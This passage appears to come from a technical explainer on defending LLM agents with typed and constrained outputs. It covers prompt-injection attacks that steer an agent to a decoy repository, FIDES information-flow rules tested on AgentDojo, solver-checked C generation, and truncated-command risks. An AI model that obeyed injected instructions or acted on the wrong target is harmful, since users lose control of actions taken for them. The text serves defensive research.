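Sometimes the attacker can only make the agent less useful, such as by changing the answer to "Is this issue marked as critical?" from true to false. The attack becomes a security problem when the agent has to pick one item from several. If the agent is looking for a particular software repository, an attacker can prepare another one that the isolated model mistakes for it. The agent then performs a permitted action, with valid arguments, on the wrong repository. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about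 each candidate separately and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

Attacks on averages are harder, because the isolated model reads each review in a separate call and an instruction in one review can't affect the others. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses the median score, so an attacker would have to write five of nine reviews to control the median.

Some questions, such as what new feature a user is requesting, can't be answered with a typed value like a number or a choice from a list. For these, Nikolić and colleagues let the isolated model return text if the user approves it first. In tests on the software platform GitLab, this restored the agent's success rate to that of an undefended agent. But the protection then depends on the user recognising malicious text.

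*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that combines typed values with rules about where data came from. FIDES uses constrained decoding to keep the isolated model's answers within a schema. It also labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and checks the labels before each important action. For example, a rule can stop the agent from sending a message to an outside address if an untrusted email has influenced its plan. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, when it had suitable rules. Without these rules, practical attacks succeeded against all the agents tested, including FIDES. The schema was a useful part of the defence, but it didn't replace a decision about which actions to permit.

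Costa and colleagues add that models misunderstand requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. If an agent has to choose whether to refund order 1041 or order 1014, and both exist, a mask built from the list of orders will accept either.

### Safety rules for generated programs

No closed list can contain all the programs that a user might need. The alternative is to state what every permitted program must satisfy. AGDecode, which Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, published in October 2026, does this for programs in the language C. One of their examples is an unfinished function:

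```
void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

The second line requests memory and stores its address in x. If no memory is available, x is a null pointer, which points to nothing, and the third line must not write to it. The third line also divides by num, which might be zero. Nothing the model writes afterwards can repair either fault. The same division would be safe if the model had first written a line that leaves the function when x is null or num is zero, but a context-free grammar accepts the code with or without that line.

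AGDecode builds on Knuth's attribute grammars. Its attributes include which variables the program has set and what must be true at each point. The rule for division, for instance, contains the condition that the second number isn't zero. In an unfinished program, some parts of the derivation are still missing, so AGDecode represents them as holes and leaves the values that depend on them open. For each token that the model proposes, it then takes these steps:

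1. Add the token to the program and narrow the holes to what can still follow.
2. Translate the rules and the open values into logical formulas.
3. Ask a solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, whether some way of filling the holes satisfies every condition on every path through the program.
4. Forbid the token if there is no such way.

A simple record of declared names can't provide this kind of analysis, because it requires following how values change. Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if the solver always answers correctly. No solver can do that for every program, so AGDecode needs a policy for queries the solver can't resolve. Its conservative mode forbids the token, which may exclude safe programs. Its speculative mode accepts the token, and a later check may settle the question because each check covers the whole text so far.

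The experiments enforced three rules: no use of a null pointer, no division by zero and no use of a variable before it has a value. CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023, worked on 77 programming problems at three temperatures. AGDecode ran in speculative mode and gave the solver five seconds for each check. Over all three temperatures, the 11,804 checks ended as follows:

| Solver's answer | Share of checks | Median time |
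|---|---|---|
| No safe completion exists | 43% | 1 to 2 milliseconds |
| A safe completion exists | 34% | 1.1 to 2.0 seconds |
| No answer within the limit | 23% | 5 seconds |

Rejecting a token took almost no time, but confirming one usually took over a second. The time depended less on the length of the program than on what the model was in the middle of writing. After `arr[i`, the solver has to consider every expression that begins with i. Once the statement is finished, only one expression is left and the check becomes easy. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking after each statement is more practical than checking after each token.

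The experiments show that the method can run, but give little evidence of how much safer it makes programs. Maghera and colleagues don't report what share of the finished programs obeyed the rules, or how the model performed without the constraint. The prompt also told the model to check its pointers. The clearest evidence is a single case in which the model wrote `assert(arr)`, a line that stops the program if `arr` is null. When the researchers removed this line, AGDecode no longer let the model read from `arr`.

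The model could also get stuck. If it wrote an asterisk to follow a pointer before it had checked any pointer, it almost always failed to complete the program. Going back and choosing another token would help, but the prototype couldn't go back. This limitation is a particular problem in speculative mode, because a later check may find a fault without showing which unchecked token caused it.

People still have to write the grammar and all the conditions by hand, which Maghera and colleagues call complex and highly prone to error. They covered only part of C and did not fully describe the computer's memory, so a program that reads past the end of an array could still satisfy all three rules. A function that should sort a list but returns immediately could also satisfy them, because it uses no pointers and performs no division. Excluding it would require a rule that defines sorting.

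### Leaving room for "unknown"

Rules that exclude dangerous outputs can also exclude honest ones. The grammar with 15 answers, like the list grammar, has no output for "nobody passed". It also has none for "the model doesn't know", which the software may need to treat differently. Adding an empty list brings the number of outputs to 16, and adding "unknown" brings it to 17. This raises the limit from 3.9 to 4.1 bits, so security barely decreases.

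Without these options, the decoder produces a definite answer even when the model is uncertain. A model that would usually output "I don't know" might return `(A,C)`, and the program that receives this answer has no way to distinguish it from one the model would have given every time.

Offering "unknown" doesn't ensure that the model chooses it when it should. The program around the model can partly compensate, as in Eisenach and colleagues' system, which turns crashes and unusable replies into "unclear". The software then needs to handle that value sensibly, such as by passing the case to a person.

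OpenAI's service exempts refusals from the required format, but with a locally run decoder, a model can refuse only if the grammar allows it. Researchers have also found that format constraints can weaken a model's refusals.

Software must also check that an output is complete before acting on it, because one cut off at the token limit may still be valid by itself. Suppose a model is writing this command to remove one person's results from a database:

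```
DELETE FROM results WHERE name = 'A'
```

If the output stops after `results`, the text so far is still valid SQL, and running it deletes everyone's results. The list grammar doesn't have this problem, because no ntuple is the beginning of a longer one. An ntuple that is cut short always lacks its closing parenthesis, so the software can detect the error. A command format can get the same protection if it requires an end mark and the software refuses to run anything without one.
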